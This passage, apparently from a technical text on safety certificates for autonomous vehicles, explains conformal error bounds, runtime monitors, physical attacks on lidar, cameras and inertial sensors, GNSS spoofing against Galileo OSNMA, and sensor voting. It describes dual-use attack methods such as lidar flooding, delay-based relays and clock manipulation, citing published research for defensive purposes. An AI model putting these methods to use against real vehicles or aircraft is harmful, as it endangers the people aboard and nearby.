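Suppose engineers run a network on 99 images that played no part in its training, compare its estimates with the true distances, and sort the 99 errors from smallest to largest. For 95% coverage, the bound is the 95th smallest error. If that error is 0.8 m, the bound is 0.8 m. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, give the general rule. With N errors and an acceptable miss probability α, the position in the sorted list is

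(N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

For a list of 99 errors, the 95% bound is the 95th smallest, because adding the error on one new image makes 100 errors, and 100 × 0.95 = 95. If all 100 images come from the same source, the new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the order, so it has a 95% chance of being among the 95 smallest. This requires only that the errors be exchangeable, which means that every ordering of them is equally likely. Their distribution can be a bell curve or any other shape.

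The 95% is an average over possible sets of 99 calibration images, so the bound from a particular set may cover more or less than 95% of future images. By chance, some sets contain unusually easy images, and about one set in 20 gives a bound that covers fewer than 91% of new images.

The 95% is also an average over all states. A network's error might stay within the bound in slow traffic and exceed it mostly at high speed, where the braking check has the least room for error.

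The guarantee no longer holds when the new image comes from a different source than the calibration images. If the 99 calibration images show sunny roads and the next one shows fog, the new error is not equally likely to have any rank among the 100 errors, and will probably be one of the largest. The same applies to images from a city with unfamiliar road markings. An adversary breaks the assumption deliberately by choosing an image that the network gets wrong.

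Successive images from one drive are also a problem, because errors that cluster in time are not exchangeable. Engineers can instead set a separate bound for each moment of a drive and divide the permitted risk among them. To cover a ten-second run of 100 images with 95% probability, each bound then needs 99.95% coverage, which takes at least 1,999 recorded runs. Treating a whole run as one data point takes far fewer. With 99 recorded runs, engineers can note the largest error in each and use the 95th smallest of those as the bound. This bound covers every image of a new run with 95% probability, as long as the new run resembles the recorded ones. A different controller would take the car through different states, so changing the controller means recording new runs.

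A single error bound for a whole run has to be wide enough to cover the largest error. Geng and colleagues get narrower bounds by dividing the possible states into regions and computing a separate bound for each. They then calculate every state the system could reach if its errors stay within those bounds. In tests with a simulated car climbing a hill and a one-tenth-scale racing car, these sets of reachable states were significantly smaller than those computed from bounds that depend only on time.

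In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) address what happens when a system moves to a new environment. They first use data from the original environment to build a model with a range for each probability, and prove a minimum chance of safety for any system within those ranges. They then collect data in the new environment and calculate how likely it is that the system's behaviour there still falls within the ranges. The result has two probabilities, for example 90% confidence that the system is safe in at least 95% of runs. This helps with a planned move, but not with an unplanned change during operation, such as fog arriving halfway through a drive.

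### Real cameras and unfamiliar images

Most of these guarantees, including the contracts for lane keeping, the TaxiNet proof and the braking results, concern simulated cameras. Akinwande and colleagues state that no formal guarantee connects their camera model to the camera it replaces. Sun and colleagues' quadcopter is closer to practice, and *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains* uses Google Earth images of runways alongside rendered ones. A conformal bound can apply to a real camera if the calibration images come from that camera, but engineers then need another instrument to measure the true state for each image.

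A natural objection is that all four methods only replace the assumption that the network is accurate with the assumption that a dataset or an image model represents the world. Geng and colleagues say that the validity of generated images as a substitute for real ones remains in question. *LARD 2.0* (2026) reports that studies of aircraft landing typically rely on proprietary data or a single simulator, and rarely describe in detail how the dataset was designed.

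The objection is correct, although other people can at least inspect and extend a dataset. The usual reply is that the machine doesn't have to rely on the dataset alone, because a monitor can check each new image and switch to a backup when something looks wrong.

One kind of monitor checks whether the parts of an estimate are consistent with each other. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) adapts the consistency test used in satellite receivers. A network finds landmarks in the image and attaches an uncertainty to each. In *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (2026), the landmarks have known coordinates and include the four runway corners. These corners give eight image coordinates, two more than the six unknowns in the aircraft's position and orientation, and the extra two make the check possible. If the network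 misplaces one corner, its position will usually be inconsistent with the other three. If the network picks out a parallel runway of the same size, all four corners are consistent even though the estimated position is wrong. *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (2026) also adopts aviation's protection levels.

Another kind of monitor scores how different an image is from the training data and raises an alarm above some threshold. If 1% of ordinary images exceed the threshold, a camera taking ten images a second triggers a false alarm every ten seconds on average, and a car that brakes for each one is unusable. A higher threshold reduces false alarms but misses more unfamiliar images. The score also doesn't measure whether the network's estimate is wrong. Astorga and colleagues show a simulated three-lane road on which the network found only two lanes, so the controller placed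 the car in the wrong one. An image like this isn't guaranteed to get a high score.

*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) tests a related safeguard on 45 simulated drives, in varied weather, in which vision errors had led an automated cruise control to violate its safety condition. The safeguard computes the set of true states that could have produced the network's estimate. If any of them is dangerous, it gives the controller the riskiest one instead of the original estimate. This prevented the violation in 33 drives and failed in 12, or 27%. Drives with the correction took only 2.8% longer on average.

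Miao and colleagues think the failures may come from sets that didn't contain the true state. The safeguard learned those sets from data, so it shares the weakness it is meant to correct. The 27% also applies only to the kinds of weather and road they simulated, and engineers can't measure a miss rate for conditions they haven't thought of.

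## How false physical signals produce false measurements

Fog and unfamiliar roads can mislead a perception system, and an attacker can do so deliberately by directing light, sound or radio waves at a sensor or by holding a magnet near it.

A false physical signal enters before the sensor produces a reading, so neither signing the readings nor encrypting the connection between the sensor and the computer prevents a false measurement. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) adds that such an attack is hard to recognise because it needs no physical contact and does not interfere with the processing or transmission of the digital measurement.

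A sensor can respond to the wrong kind of signal. For example, Xiao and colleagues describe how a laser aimed at a microphone can produce a voice recording. The light heats part of the microphone, the heat makes that part move, and the microphone converts the movement into a voltage, as it would with sound.

### Lidar

A lidar sends out a laser pulse and times the echo:

distance = speed of light × time / 2.

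A lidar places an object 40 m away when the echo of its laser pulse returns after 267 nanoseconds. But its receiver accepts any light of the right wavelength that arrives during the measurement. An attacker can therefore add points to the scan by sending false echoes, or remove points by masking the real ones.

In early experiments, attackers recorded a lidar's pulses and sent them back. This takes time, so the false object can't appear closer than the attacker. To make it appear closer, the attacker has to predict when the lidar will fire and send the false echo early. This is possible with some older lidars because they fire in a fixed pattern. *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of this attack on a car travelling at 60 km/h. When the car was 20 to 30 m from the position of a false wall, its lidar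 reported about 1,000 points on the wall.

An attacker who can predict the pulses can also hide a real object by moving its points far into the distance or so close that the lidar discards them. A checker like the one on the race car described earlier requires closely spaced points beyond the stopping distance. Discarded points would leave a gap, so the certificate would fail and the car would stop, but points moved into the distance would look like a clear road, and the certificate would pass.

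An attacker who floods the receiver with pulses can hide objects without having to predict anything. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) describes the resulting scan as nearly random noise, in which false points are statistically indistinguishable from real ones. Sato and colleagues expect that software could easily recognise such a scan as abnormal, but recognising it doesn't reveal what was in front of the car.

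Sato and colleagues measured the effect of flooding by driving a car with a Livox Horizon lidar toward a pedestrian standing beside the lane. They attacked the lidar from the roadside, starting when the car was about 110 m away. At 60 km/h, the detection software missed the pedestrian at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 m away. Without the attack, it detected the pedestrian every time when the car was between 40 and 10 m away.

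A car needs about 20 m to stop from 60 km/h, not counting reaction time. If it first detects a pedestrian 20 m away and takes half a second to react, it is still travelling at about 39 km/h when it reaches them.

Many automated vehicles also use lidar to work out their own position by matching each scan to a map. In tests on ground vehicles, *SLAMSpoof* (2025) shifted the position estimated by three common matching methods by more than 4.2 m, which is more than the width of a typical lane. Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) extended the attack in *D-SLAMSpoof* to cities and indoor spaces, where many distinctive features had often made earlier versions fail. They also found that comparing the lidar's position with the motion measured by inertial sensors detects the attack and limits the error.

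### Randomized timing and coded pulses

Many newer lidars vary the timing of their pulses, which defeats attacks that depend on predicting that timing. Some also send pulses in pairs with a varying interval, and accept echoes only if they are separated by the same interval. Manufacturers introduced both features to stop lidars from interfering with one another, not to resist a determined attacker.

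Randomized timing does not stop flooding, which works without predicting the pulse timing. Coded pulse pairs resist it better, but with enough false pulses, some pair will have the right interval by chance. Sato and colleagues tested this indoors on two stationary lidars with coded pairs, the Hesai AT128 and XT32. Ordinary flooding removed at most about 20% of the points in the target area. An adaptive version that used partial knowledge of the scan timing removed 100% from the AT128 and 96% from the XT32. A third lidar, the Livox Mid-360, had a simpler code that ordinary flooding could bypass.

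They then put the AT128 on a car travelling at 60 km/h. The adaptive attack hid the pedestrian every time at distances between 40 and 70 m. Between 20 and 30 m its success rate was 50%, but the software detected the pedestrian only 49% of the time at that distance even without an attack, so this is little evidence that the attack worked there.

A longer code would be harder to match by chance. But it requires more pulses, and eye safety limits the total laser power. Using more of that power for the code also shortens the lidar's range.

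Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues (2026), in *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit*, kept to two pulses and also varied their relative strength. If the lidar sends a pair with interval Δt and strength ratio r, it accepts an echo only if

|measured interval − Δt| ≤ τ and |measured ratio − r| ≤ ε,

where τ and ε are small tolerances. Both pulses travel the same path and reflect off the same surface, which weakens them equally, so a real echo keeps the ratio. A flood of false pulses may match the interval by chance but is much less likely to match both.

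With a pedestrian 40 m away, flooding made every measurement fail without the new check, while 73% were correct with it. The test was indoors, and the chip did not yet run the check in real time. Instead, the researchers scanned the scene at two laser strengths and applied the check to the recordings afterwards. They note that the check would need a further defence against an attacker who relays the lidar's own pulses, since these already have the right interval and ratio.

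The other 27% of measurements were lost. A checker that treats missing measurements as unknown space will sometimes stop a car unnecessarily, but one that treats them as clear road gives the attacker the result they wanted.

*PhantomLiDAR* (2025) shows that electromagnetic interference, like laser pulses, can manipulate a lidar's output. The interference can reach the receiving circuit, the internal monitoring sensors and the parts that steer the beam. These parts remain vulnerable despite strict testing for electromagnetic compatibility.

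### From a missing obstacle to a collision

Sato and colleagues also tested how the attack affected a vehicle's movements. They used a small automated vehicle running Autoware.ai, a popular open-source driving program, with a VLP-32c lidar, an older type with a predictable pattern. Without the attack, the vehicle stopped 7 m before an inflatable mock car the size of an SUV. When they flooded the lidar, most of the mock car's points disappeared. The program switched from following an object to driving forward, and the vehicle hit the mock car at about 5 km/h.

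The attack changed the program's estimate of the distance to the nearest obstacle. With the mock car in view, the program detected an obstacle a few metres ahead, but under attack it detected none.

At 5 km/h, a vehicle that brakes at 5 m/s² can stop in about 0.2 m. Given the true distance, the braking check would have let the vehicle approach but stopped it before contact. Because the estimate contained no obstacle, the check would have kept passing until the collision. The 2 m error margin in the earlier example would not have helped, because the attack removed the obstacle from the estimate instead of moving it by a metre or two.

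In a second test, the vehicle was travelling at 15 km/h when the attack added a false wall. It stopped in front of the wall and stayed there while the attack continued. A checker that brakes whenever it cannot accept a certificate would probably do the same. Stopping is safe on an empty test road but could cause a crash on a busy one.

Neither test combined high speed with automated driving. The car that passed the pedestrian at 60 km/h did not respond to its lidar data, and the test site was too small to run the automated vehicle that fast. Sato and colleagues think a high-speed collision is very likely feasible but have not demonstrated one.

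### Cameras

A camera measures only how much light reaches each pixel, and software infers the rest. An attacker can therefore interfere with the light measurement, or leave it accurate and mislead the software.

Strong glare can push a camera's pixels to their maximum value, which erases any detail in that part of the image. Glare can also create false distances in a stereo camera, which calculates distance from how far an object shifts between two images. With lenses 12 cm apart and a focal length of 800 pixels, an object 20 m away shifts by 4.8 pixels, and one 10 m away shifts by 9.6. Glare that appears in different places in the two images can therefore look like a nearby object. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles*, reviewed 121 papers and concluded that such an error could make a vehicle brake or drift. They also list lasers that make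 a camera misread traffic lights.

Cameras can respond to infrared light that people cannot see. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) note in *The Next Frontier in AV Security* that car cameras have infrared filters, so an invisible laser needs far more power to affect them.

A camera can be working perfectly when someone projects a picture of a pedestrian onto the road, because it correctly measures the light from the picture. Attackers can also project an image in short bursts to evade anomaly-detection software. Some drones use a downward-facing camera to hold their position relative to the ground. Projected light can create features that appear stationary, which causes the drone to drift, especially indoors or at low altitude.

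Patterns printed on stickers or posters exploit the neural network that interprets the image. An attacker searches by computer for a pattern that makes the network misread a road sign or miss a vehicle, often testing it across many simulated angles, distances and lighting conditions. Zhang and colleagues explain that these attacks are hardest when the vehicle and the object are moving and far apart, because the camera's view keeps changing while the printed pattern stays the same. Lasers and glare, by contrast, work less well on nearby objects, which fill more of the image and show more detail.

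A brief error can affect later software. Zhang and colleagues changed a nearby car's label to "motorcycle" for half a second in recorded driving data. The tracking program discarded the car's history and started a new track, which was too short for the prediction program to use, so the vehicle no longer had a forecast of where the car was going. The researchers inserted the wrong label themselves, so the experiment shows how the error spreads but not how reliably a physical pattern could cause it.

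Commercial systems may also behave differently from the networks researchers usually test. Security Boulevard reports on a study of commercial traffic-sign readers in which some published attacks succeeded 100% of the time against particular functions, but the results did not generalise. An important reason was that these systems store signs they have already detected.

### Inertial sensors

An accelerometer on a chip contains a tiny mass on springs. When the device accelerates, the mass shifts, and a circuit measures the shift. A gyroscope measures rotation in a similar way, using a mass that vibrates. These structures also respond strongly to sound at certain frequencies, and the circuit registers the resulting movement as acceleration or rotation.

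*Siren Song* (2025), which studies attacks on virtual and augmented reality headsets, models the accelerometer's reading as

measured acceleration = true acceleration + A₀A₁ cos(2πFt + φ).

Here F is the frequency of the sound, A₁ is the strength of its effect, A₀ accounts for how much the sound weakens on the way, and φ is its starting point in the cycle.

Averaging may not remove the false term, even though it is positive half the time and negative half the time. Sampling can make a fast signal look slow, as with the wheel-speed sensor, and if the sound completes a whole number of cycles between samples, the false acceleration looks constant. A strong signal can also overload the amplifier, and if the amplifier cuts off one side of the wave more than the other, the average shifts.

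A small constant error in measured acceleration causes growing errors in the speed and position that a machine calculates from it. A false acceleration of 0.1 m/s² produces a speed error of 1 m/s and a position error of 5 m after ten seconds. If a certificate allows for 2 m of position error, its state premise would be false after just over six seconds unless another sensor corrected the estimate.

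According to *Banshee* (2026), researchers tested earlier acoustic attacks on a toy car, smartphones and drone flight controllers. *Banshee* uses sound to push a commercial drone's motorised camera mount consistently in a chosen direction, so the drone's tracking software loses its target or follows a different one.

Drones are particularly exposed to acoustic attacks because they depend on inertial sensors to stay stable and may correct their motion 400 times a second. However, Zhang and colleagues caution that these attacks require close range and precise alignment. Background noise, shielding and the way the sensor is mounted can weaken an attack. Some flight controllers carry several inertial sensors with different resonant frequencies, so one tone is less likely to affect all of them.

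### Component tests and whole-vehicle tests

Most published studies of attacks do not follow the effects as far as an actuator. Of the 48 studies of attacks on automated driving that Khan and colleagues reviewed, 15 included real-world tests and the other 33 relied on recorded data or simulation. Zhang and colleagues found that researchers had tested only 4 of 59 attacks on object detection or localization against a system that combines several sensors.

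Neither figure is a count of attacks on whole vehicles, since a real-world test may involve only a sensor on a table. Sato and colleagues give a more direct count for lidar, listing eight earlier studies that physically attacked a lidar to add or remove objects. Three of these involved moving targets, none faster than 5 km/h relative to the attacker. Sato and colleagues' own study was the first to involve a vehicle controlled by driving software.

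For cameras, Li and colleagues list 29 attacks on visual perception and classify 14 as physical. They list real-world data as the test material for four of the 14, and datasets, web images or simulators for the other ten. A study listed under a dataset may also have included a physical test, so these counts are only a rough guide.

The gap has practical causes. Khan and colleagues explain that whole-vehicle tests need closed tracks, safety drivers and expensive instrumented cars. Simulators are cheaper, but common ones do not model how a laser interacts with a lidar's receiver or a camera's filter. Manufacturers also rarely let academic researchers examine how their vehicles combine sensors.

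Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers doubt whether sensor attacks are practical outside the laboratory. There are good reasons for this doubt. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) points out that lidar spoofing requires precise aiming, tight timing and continuous contact with the sensor, which is hard to maintain on a moving vehicle. An attack that works on one program may also have no effect on a complete system. For example, one published attack makes a prediction program expect a parked car to move, but Zhang and colleagues note that Baidu's Apollo driving software would not run a prediction for a stationary car.

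The experiments at 60 km/h counter much of the objection about lidar. Sato and colleagues kept their aim on the moving car from 110 m away, while earlier studies reached at most 15 m. Flooding does not require precise timing. It must continue throughout the approach, but a car at 60 km/h takes only three seconds to go from 70 m to 20 m away from a pedestrian.

Researchers have used lidar spoofing to make an automated vehicle hit an obstacle, so a certificate cannot rest on the assumption that such spoofing is impossible. These results do not show that a commercial robotaxi would crash, because robotaxis usually also have cameras and radar, and Sato and colleagues acknowledge that companies such as Waymo may have their own countermeasures. The evidence of danger to a whole car is weaker for attacks on cameras and inertial sensors than for attacks on lidar.

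The weakness matters even without an attack. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From bits to atoms*, note that an unlucky reflection can cause the same perception failure as a hostile laser pulse. Sato and colleagues recommend that vehicles monitor whether their sensors are usable and have a fail-safe response, such as slowing down, when they are not. That could help in both cases if the vehicle detects the problem while it still has room to slow down.

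## Counterfeit satellite positioning signals and signal authentication

Researchers carried out most of the documented attacks on lidars and cameras, but aircraft and ships now encounter hostile signals that interfere with satellite positioning every day. Europe's Galileo satellites broadcast cryptographic codes that help receivers reject false signals. The codes protect the contents of the satellites' messages but not their arrival times, which a receiver also uses to compute its position.

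### Position from arrival times

Each satellite broadcasts a ranging code and a much slower navigation message. The code is a known, repeating sequence of very short pulses, and the message contains the satellite's orbit and the time. The receiver generates its own copy of the code and shifts it until it lines up with the incoming code, which gives the arrival time. It uses the message to work out where the satellite was and when the code left. It needs at least four satellites to solve for its position and clock error together.

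The structure of civilian signals is public so that any manufacturer can build a receiver. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Practical Spoofing Attacks against Galileo OSNMA with Time-Synchronization Manipulation* that this also lets attackers forge the signals. The signals arrive with a power of only about 10⁻¹⁶ watts, which a transmitter 1 km away with a clear path can match using less than a millionth of a watt.

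Jamming prevents a receiver from computing its position, while spoofing causes it to compute a false one. A spoofer can generate counterfeit signals or replay genuine ones. In the simplest replay, an attacker records all the signals at one antenna and rebroadcasts them from another. This delays every signal equally, which shifts the receiver's clock estimate but leaves the computed position at the recording antenna.

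A sudden jump in position would look suspicious, so a careful attacker begins with counterfeit signals that match the real ones. In a method described by Wang and colleagues, a device near the victim estimates the victim's position and speed to align the signals. The attacker slowly raises their power until the receiver follows them, and can then shift their timing. If the false position moves away from the true one at 0.5 m/s, the error reaches 30 m after a minute without any jump.

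In 2013, a University of Texas team led by Todd Humphreys broadcast counterfeit GPS signals from the deck of the yacht White Rose of Drachs at sea, with the owner's permission. The counterfeit signals gradually replaced the real ones and then shifted the ship's computed position sideways. The navigation equipment raised no alarm, and the crew corrected for a drift that had not happened, which put the yacht on a parallel course hundreds of metres from the intended one.

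### Interference with aircraft and ships

The airline association IATA (2026) counted a provisional 57.1 losses of GPS signal per 1,000 flights in 2025, up from 28.1 in 2021. Reports of jamming rose by 67% and reports of spoofing by 193% between 2023 and 2025, according to Aviación al Día's *2025 IATA Annual Safety Report* (2026).

Interference is far more common in some regions. A joint report by six countries found that it disrupted nearly 123,000 flights over Poland, the Baltic states, Finland and Sweden between January and April 2025. In April it affected more than 27% of flights there, according to GPS World's *123,000 flights disrupted by GNSS jamming*. Latvia's Civil Aviation Agency reports that the International Telecommunication Union confirmed the source was on Russian territory. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reports suspected spoofing of more than 700 flights in Gulf air corridors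 by March 2026. On 9 November 2026, suspected jamming affected dozens of aircraft over the Netherlands (Noëth, 2026, *Dozens of aircraft affected by suspected GPS jamming over The Netherlands*).

Ships have the same problem. In June 2025, during fighting between Israel and Iran, the maritime data company Windward reported disrupted positions on nearly 1,000 ships a day in the Gulf and the Strait of Hormuz.

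None of these figures is a count of successful deceptions. IATA's *GPS Signal Interference* (2025) gives 0.77 reported events per 1,000 flights for January 2023 to September 2024, 50 to 70 times lower than the rate of recorded signal losses in those years. The recorded losses may also omit the most successful attacks, because a receiver that accepts a counterfeit signal hasn't lost its signal.

Interference affects more than the position on the pilot's display. IATA also lists the loss of terrain and wind shear functions and of ADS-B, which broadcasts an aircraft's position to controllers and other aircraft. A terrain warning system compares the aircraft's position with a stored map, so it depends on the same receiver as the navigation display. Interference can therefore make systems that look separate fail together, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Boeing now collects data on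 such symptoms from its fleet (Thomas, Murphy and colleagues, 2026, *Boeing's Approach to Mitigating the Impacts of GNSS RFI*).

### How Galileo authenticates its messages

Galileo's scheme, called Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA), has only 40 bits available every two seconds from each participating satellite. A message authentication code, or tag, is much shorter than an ordinary digital signature, but checking a tag requires the secret key, and anyone with the key can also forge tags. To prevent such forgeries, Galileo discloses each key only after receivers have stored the tag.

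The process runs in blocks of 30 seconds:

1. The satellite broadcasts its navigation message, and the receiver stores it.
2. In the next block, the satellite broadcasts a 40-bit tag computed from the message, the time and a key that is still secret.
3. In the third block, it broadcasts the key.
4. The receiver checks that the key is genuine.
5. The receiver uses the key to compute the tag for the stored message. If the result matches the stored tag, the message came from Galileo and nobody has altered it.

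For step 4, Galileo uses a hash function, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The operator starts with a random secret key and hashes it repeatedly to produce a long chain:

Kᵢ = Hash(Kᵢ₊₁).

The satellites then publish the chain in reverse, starting with the key the operator computed last. A receiver checks each new key by hashing it once, which should give the previous key. If the receiver has missed an hour, it hashes the new key about 120 times to reach the last one it knows. The first published key, K₀, carries an ordinary digital signature. An attacker who knows every key published so far still can't compute the next one, and a random guess at a 40-bit tag succeeds about once in a trillion attempts.

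Only some satellites transmit these codes at any time, so they also send tags for the messages of the others.

### The need for an independent clock

Once Galileo has published a key, anyone can use it to make valid tags. If a receiver's clock is two minutes slow, an attacker can take a key that Galileo published a minute ago, write a false message and compute its tag. The attacker then broadcasts the message, tag and key in the right order with old time stamps. Every check succeeds, and the time stamps agree with the receiver's clock.

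The receiver therefore needs to know the time from another source. The European Union's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) Receiver Guidelines* (2024) require synchronisation within 30 seconds, in practice a clock error of less than 15 seconds either way. Receivers with poorer clocks can use special tags whose keys come five minutes later. A clock that drifts one second a day stays within 15 seconds for about two weeks. The guidelines warn against simply resetting the clock from the satellites, because the time a receiver computes from authenticated messages is not itself authenticated.

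Wang and colleagues tested what happens when an attacker controls the other time source. One commercial receiver, which got its time from the internet, rejected signals replayed more than 30 seconds late, but it accepted a replay about 150 seconds old after the researchers falsified the internet time. A second receiver accepted a replay more than two days old. With old keys, the researchers could also forge new messages, and they made the second receiver report four locations of their choice around the world.

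The attack requires access to the receiver's time source but does not break the cryptography. The researchers' small transmitter worked reliably only up to 4 m away, although stronger equipment could extend the range. Wang and colleagues recommend using authenticated internet time and rejecting implausible backward time jumps. A certificate that relies on OSNMA still assumes that the receiver's clock is correct.

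### How long verification takes, and who offers it

A receiver that follows the five steps exactly as written needs 90 to 119 seconds after switching on to get its first authenticated fix, even if it already holds the necessary keys. Galan, Fernandez-Hernandez and colleagues reduced the average to 68.8 seconds under open sky, with a best case of 44 seconds. They combined fragments from several satellites and reused navigation data that had not changed between blocks (*Improving Galileo OSNMA Time To First Authenticated Fix*, 2024).

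The European Union's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) Service Definition Document (SDD)* (2025) gives more cautious figures. A receiver that holds current keys should get its first position from authenticated data within 130 seconds in 95% of cases, but one that has to collect all its keys from the satellites may need up to six hours. The delay matters less after the first position, because orbit data change slowly and the receiver can keep using the last authenticated set while it waits for new tags.

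OSNMA became operational on 24 July 2025. A year later, several manufacturers had built it into professional receivers, including the tachographs in new European trucks, according to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026). Standards for civil aviation receivers are also starting to include it.

Two other schemes would protect the ranging code as well. Galileo's Signal Authentication Service encrypts the code on a separate frequency. A receiver downloads an encrypted copy of part of the code in advance and records the incoming signal. When the satellites broadcast the right OSNMA key, the receiver decrypts the copy and compares it with the recorded signal. Galileo began testing the encryption in December 2025, according to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway*.

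Chimera, the GPS counterpart, inserts secret markers into the ranging code and reveals the key shortly afterwards. The receiver then uses the key to check whether the markers were in the signal it recorded. Cole and Shah (2026), in *Global Navigation Satellite System (GNSS) Fast Channel Chimera Marker Key Package*, describe a slow version, in which the satellites deliver the key information over minutes, and a fast version, which sends keys over the internet. On the experimental US satellite NTS-3, each fast key covers 1.5 or 6 seconds of signal.

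| Scheme | Protects the message | Protects the ranging code | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galileo OSNMA | Yes | No | Operational |
| Galileo Signal Authentication Service | Yes | Yes | In testing |
| Chimera | Yes | Yes | Experiment on NTS-3, proposed for GPS |

An operational GPS authentication service is not close. *DOT Liaisons to the GPS Enterprise* (Hansen and Skalski, April 2026) describes a mandate for the US Department of Transportation to develop requirements and an implementation strategy.

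### Authentic messages with false distances

OSNMA tests whether a message is less than about 30 seconds old, and light travels 9 million km in that time. To measure a distance to within 1 m, a receiver must measure the arrival time to within about 3 billionths of a second. An attacker can therefore falsify the distances completely while staying far below OSNMA's limit.

Suppose that to shift a receiver's computed position, an attacker must make one satellite appear 40 m closer and another 40 m farther away. The attacker can't make a relayed signal arrive before the real one, but they can leave the first signal undelayed, delay the second by the equivalent of 80 m, and delay the others by amounts in between. The receiver attributes the average delay of 40 m to a clock error of 0.13 microseconds and computes the false position. Every authentication tag is valid because the relayed messages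 are genuine.

This takes more skill than rebroadcasting all the signals together, because the attacker has to separate the satellites' signals or reconstruct each one. Rebroadcasting them together also works against authenticated messages, but it can only make the receiver compute the position where the attacker recorded the signals. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier attack that kept the replay delay within 30 seconds and succeeded against a receiver with OSNMA.

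The receiver computes its position from unverified distances, so according to the European Union's guidelines, the position "cannot be considered authenticated".

Protecting the ranging code with unpredictable markers or encryption would remove some of these options, because an attacker could no longer generate the code freely. But a relay passes on the secret parts of the code along with everything else, so these schemes don't prove that a signal came straight from the satellite.

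### Other checks in the receiver

The guidelines recommend combining OSNMA with checks on the signal, the clock and the vehicle's motion, but they give no detection rates.

A receiver with two or more antennas can detect counterfeit signals by their direction. Real signals come from satellites all over the sky, while a single transmitter sends all its counterfeits from one direction. The signals have a wavelength of 19 cm, so if two antennas are 9.5 cm apart, a signal that arrives along the line between them reaches one antenna half a cycle before the other, and a signal from the side reaches both at once. This difference therefore varies among real satellites but is the same for every signal from a lone spoofer. Larger arrays can also suppress signals from a chosen direction. Hansen and Skalski report that the US has removed such antennas from its munitions export list, which makes them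 easier to use in civilian equipment. An attacker with several transmitters in different places is harder to detect this way.

A counterfeit signal that takes over from a real one usually raises the total power, and while the two overlap, they distort the pattern the receiver uses for timing. Wesson, Gross and colleagues tested a detector based on both effects in *GNSS Signal Authentication via Power and Distortion Monitoring* (2018). In more than 900,000 tests on recorded signals, it raised an alarm for every spoofing or jamming attack, with a false alarm rate below 0.6% per satellite channel. At one test a second, though, a rate of 0.6% would mean a false alarm about every three minutes on each channel. The recordings also can't represent attacks that nobody had thought of.

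A relay makes the receiver's clock appear to jump. A receiver whose oscillator rate is uncertain by one part in ten million can detect a sudden jump of a microsecond. If an attacker first jams the receiver for ten minutes, its clock could drift by up to 60 microseconds, enough to hide the delay from an 18 km relay path.

Inertial sensors can expose a counterfeit position that moves when the vehicle doesn't, but they are best at detecting fast changes. An accelerometer error of 0.01 m/s² produces a position error of only 0.5 m after ten seconds, but 18 m after a minute and 1.8 km after ten minutes. An attacker who shifts the position slowly enough can stay within that uncertainty, particularly if the navigation software keeps correcting the inertial sensors with the counterfeit position.

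These checks force an attacker to satisfy several conditions at once, which makes an attack harder and more expensive. They don't provide a probability for use in a certificate, because the detection rate depends on the type of attack.

### What a certificate may assume

If a tag verifies, it is reasonable to assume in a certificate that Galileo issued the orbit and time data and that nobody changed them, provided that the receiver works correctly, the keys are uncompromised and an independent clock is within the limit. Verification does not justify assuming that the measured distances are correct, or that the position error is within the receiver's protection level, since that bound covers satellite faults but not counterfeit signals.

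The European Union's terms of service restrict OSNMA to uses that don't affect human safety, unless certified or otherwise approved systems complement it. The EU also commits to broadcasting tags for at least four visible satellites in only 95% of 30-second periods. A checker that required fresh tags every 30 seconds might have to reject commands up to 5% of the time, even when there is no attack.

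A vehicle can still use satellite positions safely if another sensor limits the position error that counterfeit signals can cause. For example, suppose a train's odometer places its front between 470 and 530 m past the last track beacon, and a satellite receiver then reports 480 m with an error of at most 3 m. If the signals are genuine, the interval shrinks to 477–483 m. If they are counterfeit, the train could be at 529 m, and a certificate based on the narrow interval would overestimate the remaining track by at least 46 m.

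A check against the odometer would reveal a false position of 600 m but not one of 480 m. A certificate that has to hold against a spoofer must therefore prove that the command is safe at every position in the odometer interval, even when the satellite position looks more precise and every tag is valid.

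## Estimating the state when some sensors are wrong

The train in the last example could fall back on its odometer because its designers knew which sensor a spoofer could affect. Often nobody knows which sensor is wrong, and the machine has to identify it from the readings.

### Voting

Suppose four sensors measure the distance to an obstacle and read 10, 10, 14 and 14 m, and up to two of the readings may be false. The true distance could be 10 m, with the last two readings false, or 14 m, with the first two false, and no algorithm can determine which from the readings. If a fifth sensor reads 10 m, the true distance must be 10 m, because 14 m would require three false readings.

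A machine needs at least 2q + 1 sensors measuring the same quantity to outvote q false ones in every case. Detecting a fault takes only q + 1, because at least one of them is correct, so if they all agree, they are all correct. Two sensors can therefore reveal a single fault, but identifying the faulty one takes three.

Real readings rarely agree exactly, so many machines use the middle value. For readings of 9.8, 10.1, 10.3, 14 and 14 m, that is 10.3 m. If at most two of the five sensors are wrong, the middle value lies within the range of the correct readings. Here the two false readings of 14 m move it only from 10.1 to 10.3 m, which is the highest correct reading.

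Two broken sensors would rarely give the same wrong distance, such as 14 m. If four sensors read 10, 10, 13 and 17 m, the distance is usually 10 m, even though four sensors are too few to guarantee this in the worst case. An attacker or a shared physical cause can make the false readings agree.

### Sensors that measure different things

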